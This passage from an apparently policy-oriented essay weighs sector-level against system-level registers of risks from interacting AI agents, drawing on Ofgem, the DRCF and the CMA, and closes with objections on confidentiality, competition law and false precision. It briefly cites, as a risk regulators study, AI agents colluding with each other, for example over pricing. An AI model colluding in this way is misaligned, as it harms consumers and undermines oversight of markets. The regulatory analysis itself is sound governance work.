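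The division of work had not been settled that month. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *When AI Agents Meet* (2026), the notice for a follow-up seminar, includes a discussion question about which organisations are best placed to carry out the five actions.

Energy would be a sensible sector for a pilot, because Ofgem already licenses the suppliers, publishes switching data and has a control it could use if needed. The EU's combined register of technology suppliers to financial firms shows that authorities can pool this sort of information, although it covers contracts and not how agents interact.

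### One register for each sector, or one for each system?

Unlike a sector-level register, a system-level register covers a set of interacting agents and whatever they share, regardless of industry.

| | Sector-level register | System-level register |
|---|---|---|
| Powers | A regulator can often demand data and order changes | The keeper may depend on several regulators or on voluntary cooperation |
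| Coverage | Strong for licensed companies, weak for customers' own agents | Can include any agent, if the keeper can find it |
| Cost | Uses existing staff and reports, but regulators may duplicate work | Needs a new keeper and frequent changes to the boundary |
| Risks that cross sectors | Split between registers, or missing | One entry |

Suppose millions of households use AI agents to manage their energy, insurance and savings. The developer updates the underlying model, and the agents start switching providers for much smaller gains. Ofgem sees more households changing energy supplier, while financial regulators see withdrawals from banks. Each regulator might look for a cause in its own industry. A system-level register would link both changes to the update.

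A shared register would not give anyone the power to respond. Ofgem could still act only on energy suppliers, and the financial regulators only on the firms they regulate. A new body with authority over all these agents would need legislation.

Regulators can also work together without a new body. DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI*, a paper from a forum of UK regulators, covers risks that concern several of them, such as agents colluding with each other and customers finding it hard to leave a provider. The forum's members regulate competition, communications, data protection and finance. Ofgem is not a member, so the forum would need to invite it to discuss the energy entry.

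Sharing could also reduce reporting work. If ten regulators each asked five developers which firms use their models, they would send 50 requests. With a central index, each developer would report once, and all ten regulators could read the five reports.

The best arrangement is therefore probably a register for each sector, with a small shared index of models, data sources and linked entries. Each regulator would record the risks it understands and can act on, and the index would show when the same model appeared in several registers. Some risks, such as the overbooked restaurants, would still go unrecorded because no regulator is responsible for them. A system-level register would be worth the extra work where agents from many industries interact constantly and one body, such as the operator of a large platform, can see most of what they do.

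### Objections to a shared register

Companies may not want to reveal which models they use, how their agents set prices or what has gone wrong. A steward can often manage with totals, such as the number of agents on each model, but if a market has only two sellers, each can subtract its own figure and learn the other's. For more sensitive details, Hadfield and colleagues suggest that a neutral third party hold the data and disclose it only through a legal process if an agent causes harm. That would help an investigation, but a register is supposed to help before harm occurs, so the steward would need some access earlier.

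Competition law also limits what rivals can share with each other. Each company could instead send its data to the regulator separately, as chemical sites do, and the regulator could publish only delayed totals, which would be less useful to pricing agents. A regulator with legal power to demand the data faces much less risk under competition law than a voluntary industry group does.

Perhaps the most serious objection is that a list changes nothing by itself. The UK gave pandemic influenza a prominent entry but was not well prepared for Covid-19. Ofgem's charge is more encouraging, because the regulator identified a possible harm and arranged a power to deal with it in advance. But one supplier objected that a dormant rule makes regulation more complex, and an industry body pointed out that suppliers will buy energy further ahead only if they expect Ofgem to use the charge. A shared register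 would have the same difficulty. An entry needs a named person who must respond when the warning indicator passes its limit, or at least explain why they have not.

Companies might also leave a shared entry for others to deal with. One supplier argued similarly against Ofgem's charge, saying that protection from losses would give suppliers less reason to build reserves. Ofgem replied that suppliers must still meet its financial resilience rules and that the charge covers only part of their losses. But another supplier said that several companies were not meeting the capital requirements, which weakens Ofgem's reply. Linked entries would likewise keep each company responsible for its own agent only if somebody checked them. The law helps a little, because the Competition and Markets Authority says in *Agentic AI and consumers* that businesses remain responsible for pricing decisions shaped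 by AI.

A number in an official register can look more certain than it is. If a hundred firms copied the same 5% estimate into their plans, an error in it would itself be a common-cause failure. The register can instead give a range, such as 1% to 10%, and state the evidence beside it. Where nobody has run a test, "not yet estimated" is more honest than a guess. But an entry without a number is harder to rank, and a busy regulator may put it off, so the steward should set a date for the first simulation.
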